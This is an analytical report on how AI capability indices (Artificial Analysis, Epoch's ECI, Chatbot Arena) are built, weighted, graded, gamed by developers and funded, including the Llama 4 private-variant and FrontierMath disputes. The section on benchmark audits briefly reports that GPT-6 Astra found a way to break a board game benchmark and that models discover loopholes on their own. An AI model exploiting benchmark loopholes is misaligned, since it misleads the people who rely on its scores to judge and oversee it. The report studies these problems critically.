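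The main reason for these changes was saturation. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below after the January overhaul, which left plenty of room for scores to rise. By June, IFBench, a test of following instructions, no longer separated the leading models, and by September GPQA Diamond didn't either. None of the ten evaluations in version 4.0 is still in the index in its original form, but four have successors there: Terminal-Bench, AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam.

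Replacing worn-out tests is sensible, but it changes the scores of models that are themselves unchanged. On May 28, under version 4.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4, 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Nineteen days later, in its announcement of version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same two models 56 and 55. Opus 4.8's score fell by about 5 points, more than the 4.1 points it had gained over its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

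Later versions lowered scores further.

| | Version 4.0 (May) | Version 4.1 (June) | Version 4.1.1 (August) | Version 4.3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 60 | | 50 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | | 42 | | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 63 | 51 |

By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)*, the Portuguese version of its page on the model, listed Opus 4.8 at 42. That score probably comes from version 5.0 of the index. If so, the model's score fell 19 points in five months because the index changed, not because the model got worse.

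A regulator couldn't correct for this by subtracting a constant, because scores didn't all fall by the same amount. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, Claude Fable 5 lost 10 points while MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model, lost 16, so the gap between them grew from 18 points to 24. Part of the change may also come from resetting a scale. In version 4.1 the company redefined the GDPval-AA ratings so that human experts sit at 1,000, and Opus 4.8's rating fell from 1,890 to 1,638.

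Rankings have changed less than scores. Opus 4.8 stayed about a point ahead of GPT-5.5 through the June revision. But rankings can still change when scores are close. Claude Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under version 4.2, and the two tied at 53 under version 4.3, which came out the same month. Artificial Analysis notes that Fable 5.1 does better on AA-Briefcase, while Astra does better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, the two tests new in version 4.3. The tie therefore depends partly on how much weight the staff gave each test.

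Even a small patch to the index can matter when models' scores are this close. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its tests and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Epoch's revisions are smaller, partly because it keeps old benchmarks in its fit, which link the new scale to the old one. Artificial Analysis has no such link between versions. It publishes scores for models under the current version, so comparisons on a given day are fair, but a chart assembled from its announcements would show the same models' scores falling steadily.

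The company also decides when to update the index. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), its staff "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through several major model launches, then released version 4.2 early because frontier models were advancing so fast. Both decisions were reasonable for a guide to the market. If legal duties depended on the score, developers would lobby over the timing of updates.

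### What the weights favour

The four categories have equal weights, but they overlap, so some skills count for more than those weights suggest. Five of the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 are agentic, meaning that the model works through many steps with tools. Agentic evaluations make up 60% of the index, up from 40% in version 4.3. Three of the five (FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science) involve writing code or working in a terminal, and they account for 40% of the index, although the coding category is officially worth 25%. Artificial Analysis' list of its tests, *AI Model Evaluations*, labels Terminal-Bench-Science as both science and coding.

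This emphasis suits businesses that want models to do work. It would also suit a regulator worried about AI that automates software development or research, since long terminal tasks resemble that work more than exam questions do. It is much less useful for spotting a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes some security tasks, but none of the nine evaluations is mainly about hacking or weapons. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Safety Index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It doesn't measure how much harm a model could do if it complied.

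The main index is also mostly in English. Artificial Analysis tests 16 languages for a separate multilingual index. A European or Asian regulator might want to know how a model performs in the languages people there use, and the headline score would be little help. Artificial Analysis also reports speech and visual reasoning separately, though the main index does include some images. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include an image, and models that can't accept images have to answer from the text alone. Because HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, this could lower such a model's score by up to 2.7 points.

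Each score also applies to a particular configuration of a model. GPT-6 Astra has five settings for how much it reasons before answering, and Artificial Analysis evaluates them separately. Claude Fable 5's score is for a product that hands some requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This is the right test for customers, who will use the product with that handover in place. A regulator would also want to know what Fable 5 can do on its own, because someone might steal the model or find a way around its safeguards.

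### Private tests

Developers can train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so Artificial Analysis has moved towards private tests. Evaluations with unpublished questions or answers made up 20% of version 4.1, 40% of version 4.2 and 45% of version 4.3. Counted the same way, five such evaluations (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and CritPt) make up about 60% of version 5.0.1.

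This makes it harder to raise a score by memorising answers, which is probably the easiest way to game an index. But the tests aren't completely secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to those servers, and a determined company could in principle look for them in its logs. The company would not receive the answer key, but it could write its own answers or train on similar tasks.

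Private tests also prevent outsiders from checking the questions. Researchers usually find wrong answer keys by reading the published data. Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, its grading rules and a small sample version of AA-Briefcase. Someone who disputes a score can use these to criticise the method, but can't repeat the full test. Private tests are still a good choice for a ranking that developers want to climb, but a company facing legal duties because of its score could fairly complain that it couldn't inspect the evidence.

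### Models that grade models

Much of the work in these tests is too open-ended for automated checks, so Artificial Analysis uses other AI models as graders. These models help grade evaluations that make up 60% of the index's weight in version 5.0.1. The remaining 40% relies on automated checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

A grader may prefer work that resembles its own. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models to decide which of two reports has the better analysis or presentation: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It assigns each comparison to one judge, rather than having all three vote, and balances the assignments so that each judge handles a similar share. A similar panel of slightly older models marks individual requirements as passed or failed. Artificial Analysis always gives the same requirement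 to the same judge, so that every model faces the same standard.

To see how this reduces bias, suppose each judge picks its own company's models 6 percentage points more often than it should. If Claude were the only judge, a Claude model would gain 6 points in every match. With three judges, Claude decides only a third of the matches, so the average gain falls to 2 points. Against an OpenAI model, the average gain is zero, because the OpenAI judge favours that model by the same amount.

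The 2 points remain in comparisons with a model from Meta or DeepSeek, because neither company has a judge on the panel. The panel therefore does more to offset the advantages that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over each other than the advantages they have over other developers. This would be a problem when using the index to compare American and Chinese developers, since all three judges are American. A panel also doesn't correct biases that all three judges share, such as a bias toward long or polished reports.

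The other graded tests each have a single judge, always an OpenAI model. Versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna grade AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and part of FrontierCode, which together make up 45% of the index. These tests leave less room for favouritism. On HLE-Diamond the grader only checks whether an answer matches the official one, and Artificial Analysis chose the model for its agreement with human graders. On GDP.pdf the grader checks one criterion at a time and isn't told which model wrote the answer.

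When GDP.pdf joined the index in September, OpenAI's models took the top two places. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on about 33% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 28%, against 26% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's models are most likely better at the task, but a company that lost a contract or faced a new legal duty because of such a result would point out that a competitor's model graded the test. Artificial Analysis could answer that complaint by using judge models from several companies, or by checking a sample by hand and publishing the error rate for each developer.

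### Whether the indices agree

If several indices built in different ways gave the same answer, the choices behind any one of them would matter less. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although it is about how far the models in published research lag behind the best available AI.

The researchers searched a database of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used a language model to identify from the abstracts which models each paper had tested. For each paper, they subtracted the ECI score of the strongest model tested from the score of the best model available at the time. Most papers don't give the date of their experiments, so the researchers usually assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication.

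They repeated three of their analyses with Chatbot Arena, which rates models by human votes, and with the Artificial Analysis index. The units differ, so only the direction of each result is comparable across the columns.

| Result | ECI | Chatbot Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap between the tested model and the best available | 10.45 | 94.43 | 5.0 |
| Growth of the gap per year | 4.07 | 28.8 | 6.92 |
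| Median gap to a stronger model from the same family | 12.63 | 111.89 | 0 |

On all three scales, researchers usually tested models behind the frontier, and the gap was growing. Both findings also held when Gringras and Salahshoor assumed delays of zero to 365 days.

The third result covers papers that tested one model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median gap between the two is zero. The researchers used ECI scores to decide which model was stronger, so every ECI gap had to be positive, and the ECI result can't count as independent support for a gap. The Chatbot Arena result didn't have to be positive, but it agreed with the ECI.

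Gringras and Salahshoor don't identify why the Artificial Analysis scores tie. A single pair of models may be responsible. Of the 4,014 papers in the ECI version of this analysis, 2,588 compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, so if those two have the same score in the Artificial Analysis data, that alone could bring the median to zero. The study's median gaps on this index are all whole numbers, which suggests that the scores were rounded, and rounding makes ties more likely. The discrepancy may therefore be weak evidence of how the index treats current models, but it does show that a finding can depend on which index a researcher chooses.

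Effect sizes also varied between indices. The researchers calculated the share of papers that combined an outdated model with poor reporting of its settings and a sweeping claim about AI that lacked a human comparison. The share was 7.9% with Chatbot Arena, 8.9% with the ECI and 10.8% with Artificial Analysis, even though the researchers set the cut-off for "outdated" at the same percentile on each scale. Artificial Analysis scores were available for fewer papers, 55% of the total against 64% for Chatbot Arena, so some of the difference may come from the sample.

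The ECI and Chatbot Arena have a correlation of 0.93 across the 53 models that have both scores. But those models vary widely in strength, and almost any reasonable test will rank a frontier model above one from three years earlier. Regulators would mostly need to compare models near the top, and a high overall correlation does little to guarantee that the two measures agree there.

The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index have ranked the top models differently. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 was ahead in early September, and the two were level later that month. Much of the difference is probably due to the mix of tests, since Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to business projects, on which Fable 5.1 is stronger.

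## Chatbot Arena and the ways developers raise their scores

Indices can disagree because their makers chose different tests, but a score also depends on what developers do to raise it. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The team that runs it, called LMArena in 2025, renamed itself Arena in early 2026.

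### From votes to a ranking

A user types a question, gets two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks one. A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strengths of all the models together:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

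If model A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, A should win two thirds of its votes against B and four fifths against C, even if no voter has compared A with C. The Arena converts strengths into points on an Elo-like scale, where doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, which means it would win about 56% of their comparisons.

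The Arena's mathematics is close to that of the ECI, with opponents in place of benchmarks, but the Arena has no fixed tasks and no answer key. Users decide what to ask, so the mix of their questions has the same effect as the weights in a composite, and nobody controls that mix. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian would have become more likely to win over that period even if it had not improved.

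A vote also records which answer someone liked, which may not be the correct one. To reduce the effect of presentation, LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the Arena, estimated how much the length of answers and their use of headers, bold text and lists affect votes, and removed that effect from the models' scores. In May 2026 the team corrected for two more biases in votes from conversations that had begun as ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

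### Llama 4 and the private variants

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version people could download was different. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

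Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But readers had no notice that the result didn't apply to the public model. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version finished well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

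*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month and showed that the experimental Maverick was one of many variants that developers had tested on the site. Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models, and collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to trace anonymous models to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The Arena published scores only for models that their developers released, so a company could test many variants and reveal only the best result.

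Several of the lead researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies favouring anyone. It says its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. Whether the Arena treated companies equally remains in dispute, but choosing the best of many results would inflate scores even if every company had the same access.

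### Why the best of many attempts scores too high

Every Arena score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which of the two scores to publish will choose the higher one.

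Suppose a developer enters five copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and they receive scores of 1,193, 1,207, 1,201, 1,187 and 1,212 from the votes. The scores average 1,200, but the developer publishes 1,212. With more copies, the highest score tends to be further above the true score. The table shows the average gain when scores follow a normal distribution. In the middle column, the variants are identical and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to a margin of about 20. In the last column, the variants also differ in quality, and their scores have a standard deviation of 27 points.

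| Variants tested | Average gain, identical variants | Average gain, variants that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 31 |
| 10 | 15 | 42 |
| 20 | 19 | 50 |
| 50 | 22 | 61 |

Even the smaller gains can change a ranking. If developer A's model has a true score of 1,200 and developer B's has 1,210, A ranks higher about 24% of the time when each enters once. If A enters 20 identical copies and publishes the best score, it ranks higher about 78% of the time.

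LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The same arithmetic gives a roughly similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 scores is on average about 14 points too high. LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. A score that was 19 points too high after 1,200 votes would be about 7 points too high after another 2,000.

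Singh and colleagues report much larger simulated gains, about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 in another. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, since more variants should produce a larger gain. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the standard deviation of 27 in the last column, which is more than chance alone would produce with that many votes.

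The variants would therefore have to differ in how much voters like them, and a second experiment suggests that they can. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both strong on Cohere's internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. One pair doesn't show how much variants typically differ, and some of the 38-point gap is probably luck.

New votes remove the effect of luck on a variant's score, but not the effect of real differences between variants. LMArena considers these differences legitimate, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is a fair answer if the public gets the winning variant and the votes measure something the reader cares about. With Llama 4, the public did not get that variant. It is also doubtful that the votes measure what matters to a regulator, who has little reason to care whether a model uses emojis.

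### Training on voters' questions

Developers also learn from the Arena what its users ask. A developer that runs its model on its own computers sees every question the Arena sends, while one whose model runs on another company's servers may have to rely on public data or request a 20% sample. According to Singh and colleagues, OpenAI received about 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the site for users, which is reasonable but gives the leading companies more data.

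The questions are useful for training partly because some of them repeat. In January 2025, 7.3% of the questions Cohere had received in December appeared again word for word.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

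| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to a gain of about 200 points on the Arena's scale. General knowledge declined slightly.

The gain on the Arena itself would probably be smaller. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't carry over directly. The largest improvement also came from the first 30% of Arena data, and a company with millions of its own chat users already has similar data. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can get much better at pleasing Arena users without becoming more knowledgeable.

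### What the Arena changed

After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena promised to update its policies to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes. In July 2025, the team limited how often the most common questions could count, which removed about 10% of votes, and gave less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. In September, it began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

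On September 18, 2025, the Arena began marking a model's score "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Of the Arena's changes, this one deals most directly with private testing. It warns readers that a score may partly reflect luck, but it doesn't help with variants whose style appeals to voters.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every private variant and to limit how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena still hosts unreleased models under codenames and adds a model's score to the public ranking only if the company releases it. Developers can therefore still use Arena votes to choose which variant to release.

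### Training on the test

Benchmarks with answer keys are easier to train on than the Arena because their questions don't change, and a developer can do so by accident. SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from public code, which many companies use as training data. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, partly because some tests check for details that the problem description leaves out. Near-perfect scores on this benchmark are therefore weaker evidence of programming ability than they appear.

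A successor, SWE-Bench Pro, soon had problems as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), scores on the benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of its tasks are broken. If both claims are right, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Either the tests for those tasks accept wrong solutions or the model somehow has information about what they check for.

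Artificial Analysis protects its index from gaming mainly by using private tests, such as the 657 business tasks in AutomationBench-AA that the benchmark's makers did not publish. The public tests, which make up about 40% of the index, are still open to gaming.

Epoch relies more on published benchmarks, and running them itself doesn't help if a model has already seen the answers. The joint fit gives some protection, because if every developer trains on a benchmark, Epoch's method will mostly treat it as easier, and comparisons between models will change little. But if only some developers do this, their models will score too high. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index understates how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

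Epoch has also begun to audit benchmarks. In the October 8, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart announced its Benchmark Reviews, which label benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. Audits can find wrong answer keys and loopholes, including loopholes that models discover on their own. Epoch reported at the same time that GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break its board game benchmark. But a sound benchmark can still be in a model's training data, and an audit protects the index only if Epoch repairs or removes the benchmarks that fail it.

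### Choosing which results to report

A developer that runs its own tests can leave out bad results or choose the setup that produces the best ones. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the setup. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference alone corresponds to 3.4 ECI points, although the model's other results would reduce its effect on the overall score.

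The effect is larger for tasks with many steps, where the model relies on a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself with standard prompts and settings, which leaves developers little room to select results. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself, at each model's default settings, and lets readers inspect the logs. It also takes scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. However, it relies on developers' own reports for many older benchmarks. These reports mostly affect the scores of older models, so selective reporting distorts long-term trends more than comparisons of the latest releases.

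Even when a third party runs the official test, a developer can run it first and release whichever version of its model scores best. Suppose it has ten equally good versions and runs each once on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. If they pass about half the tasks on average, the best result could be nine or ten percentage points too high by chance, adding almost one point to the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. Luck in the individual attempts will even out when Artificial Analysis reruns the test, but if the chosen version happens to suit those 66 tasks, that advantage will remain.

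### Aiming at the heaviest component

Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so developers know which improvements raise the index most. Ten more percentage points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to the index, while the same gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5. Terminal-Bench-Science is probably the most tempting target because it has a weight of 15% and a small set of public tasks.

Even when the questions are private, a developer can train a model on similar tasks. This can be legitimate, since a model trained on terminal tasks may become better at terminal work in general. It is a problem when the model improves only on tests in the same style, as seems to have happened in Cohere's experiment with Arena data. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by giving no evaluation more than 15% of the weight and by replacing tests often.

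The ECI is a less obvious target because its benchmarks have no fixed weights. If a model has ten equally informative results and its developer raises one of them enough to imply a capability 10 points higher, the model's ECI rises by only about one point. But Epoch publishes its code, so a determined developer could work out which benchmarks count most for a model of a given strength. The developer could also raise scores on several similar benchmarks together, which might increase the ECI as if the model's general capability had improved.

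### Spending more computation per answer

Developers can also raise a score without changing the model, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Artificial Analysis gives reasoning models the maximum output length their developers allow, which differs from model to model. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets some limits that are the same for all models, such as 500 steps per task on AA-Briefcase and 50 on AutomationBench-AA. For most tests, Artificial Analysis also averages the scores of single attempts, so a developer gains nothing from one lucky answer among several. But a model could still generate many candidate answers internally and submit the best.

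The most useful safeguard is to show the setting each model was tested at and what the test cost. Artificial Analysis reports the cost of running its index on each model. The Arena puts the reasoning setting in the model's name, as in "gpt-6-astra-max", and lists some models separately when they run inside their developer's own coding software.

A score at the maximum setting misleads customers if that setting is too slow or expensive for everyday use. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would want the maximum, and perhaps more than an index provides. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but says that assessing frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code. Standard conditions make it harder for developers to inflate their scores, but can understate what a model could do for a well-funded user.

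## Who pays the index makers, and the FrontierMath dispute

Developers can also influence a test by paying for it. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Arena all take money from companies whose models they rank. The best-documented dispute over such funding concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that Epoch built with OpenAI's money. FrontierMath is a component of the ECI, so doubts about the benchmark also apply to part of the index.

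### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. The problems were new and unpublished, to keep them out of training data. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by an Epoch contractor, the mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to email each other about the problems.

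Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI had commissioned the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November, but OpenAI gave it only ahead of the o3 announcement on December 20.

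OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. About seven hours before OpenAI presented o3, a new version of Epoch's paper appeared, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not say at that point who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

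In January 2025 the contractor posted a complaint that contributors had been working without knowing who would get the results, and passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Epoch's associate director, confirmed this in the comments and apologised. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

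Epoch's later clarification weakens that defence. OpenAI insisted on keeping its name secret, but the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch had told some of them, and was responsible for not telling the others.

Several critics thought that some contributing mathematicians would have refused to help an AI company, or had taken part because they wanted a warning sign of dangerous progress. The contractor added that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from OpenAI.

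The main worry for anyone who relies on the scores is that OpenAI could have used the problems to improve its result. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Commenters wanted the agreement in writing, although one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept even a written promise.

A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them in other ways. It can test many small experimental models on them and keep the design changes that raise the score. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggests that a developer could also use the problems to check an automated grader of reasoning steps, then use that grader to improve its models. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". One commenter found this believable for o3 because work on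 the problems had started only around September, which left OpenAI little time to use them, but that argument doesn't cover later models.

### What the held-out problems fixed

Epoch's main safeguard was a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch could check models' answers against solutions that no developer had.

The set was not ready in time for the o3 announcement. In his apology, Besiroglu described it as though it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote around the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

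Once the set exists, Epoch can compare a model's results on the 50 held-out problems with those on the other 250. If the two groups are equally hard and the model does much better on the 250, it has probably learned some of the answers. This comparison would catch blatant cheating but could easily miss a smaller advantage. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a gap smaller than about 13 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance, so a model that scored 25% on the 250 and 15% on the held-out set would not clearly fail the check.

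The held-out set also can't reveal whether a developer has used the 250 problems to make its models better at this style of mathematics, since that would raise scores on both sets. OpenAI has the questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Other developers still don't have the same access as OpenAI. Epoch can test anyone's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers, so a competitor that doubts a result can't inspect the test. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of discussions among users of the proof-checking language Lean, one participant suggested building open benchmarks without non-disclosure agreements. That would give everyone equal access, but every developer could then train on the answers.

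A commenter writing for Epoch notes in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the o3 and o3-mini announcements each contained two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's own run of o3-mini at its high setting gave 11%. The commenter didn't know what explained the higher scores but suggested extra computation, tools or a majority vote over many attempts. Any of these could produce the gap without leaked answers.

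A difference of that size would have a modest effect on the ECI. If FrontierMath had a slope of 0.1, a score of 25% instead of 11% would add about one point to the ECI of a model with ten equally informative results. That could change the ranking of two models with close scores.

### Epoch's other income

Epoch AI now lists its donors and clients in *Funders*. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Its grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, or roughly 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch could therefore probably manage without any one AI company as a client, but it would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving.

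Epoch's list of paid work and collaborations includes four leading AI developers. OpenAI's entry is the most substantial, covering the original FrontierMath contract and, in 2026, an audit of the benchmark's data and a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a related project. Epoch evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and in 2026 it tested DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. The only work it lists for Anthropic is a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch doesn't say how much any of these companies paid. A commenter on the contractor's post used job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

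Google DeepMind also funded the research paper behind the ECI. Epoch AI describes the index itself as an independent product that it has full rights to, so DeepMind appears to have no say in how Epoch changes it.

Epoch AI's clients also include governments. It has consulted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, in 2026, for the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Epoch says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI. That is a sensible way to have influence, but it means its clients often have a lot at stake in its findings.

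Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. But these investments also give Epoch a financial interest in AI companies doing well, and a finding that progress has sped up could raise their share prices. Epoch doesn't name the stocks, so outsiders can't tell whether it holds shares in companies whose models it ranks.

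Epoch AI doesn't lobby or make policy recommendations. It might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover, but it wouldn't recommend where to set the threshold. This helps its credibility with people who disagree about regulation. Staying out of policy would be harder if a law referred to the ECI, because a technical decision such as how to treat perfect scores could then determine who has to comply.

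### Selling to the companies on the ranking

Artificial Analysis makes its rankings free to read and sells other services. Its *State of AI* report for the end of 2025 offers "the world’s leading AI labs and enterprises" subscriptions starting at $3,000 a quarter, a small sum for a large developer. The company also offers custom benchmarking and "AI Launch Support", which promises performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation" for a new model. A developer can therefore pay the company that will rank its model to help launch it, much as borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

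Investors in Artificial Analysis have other interests in AI. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng is an investor. Artificial Analysis raised its seed round from AI Grant, the programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Latent Space's notes to an interview with the founders. Friedman had also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath.

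Artificial Analysis has a "mystery shopper" policy, according to interview notes on Podverse. It registers accounts that don't use its own web domain, which makes it harder for a developer to recognise its testers and give them a better model than ordinary customers get. The policy does not affect the company's own commercial incentives.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index for models that find and fix software vulnerabilities. It is separate from the main Intelligence Index and combines three benchmarks, some contributed by partners. The launch partners include IBM and NVIDIA, which also make models that appear in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. Partners know the subject and may have realistic data that an outsider lacks, but they can steer a test towards tasks their own products do well.

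Arena depends most directly on selling evaluations. It began as a university project and in September 2025 introduced a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis based on its users' votes. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay by usage, so a large developer unhappy with its ranking could cut its spending quickly.

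Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models. So Arena sells developers information they can use to improve their models, and also ranks those models. Its customers could in principle learn more about what voters like than developers that don't pay, even if Arena counts every vote honestly.

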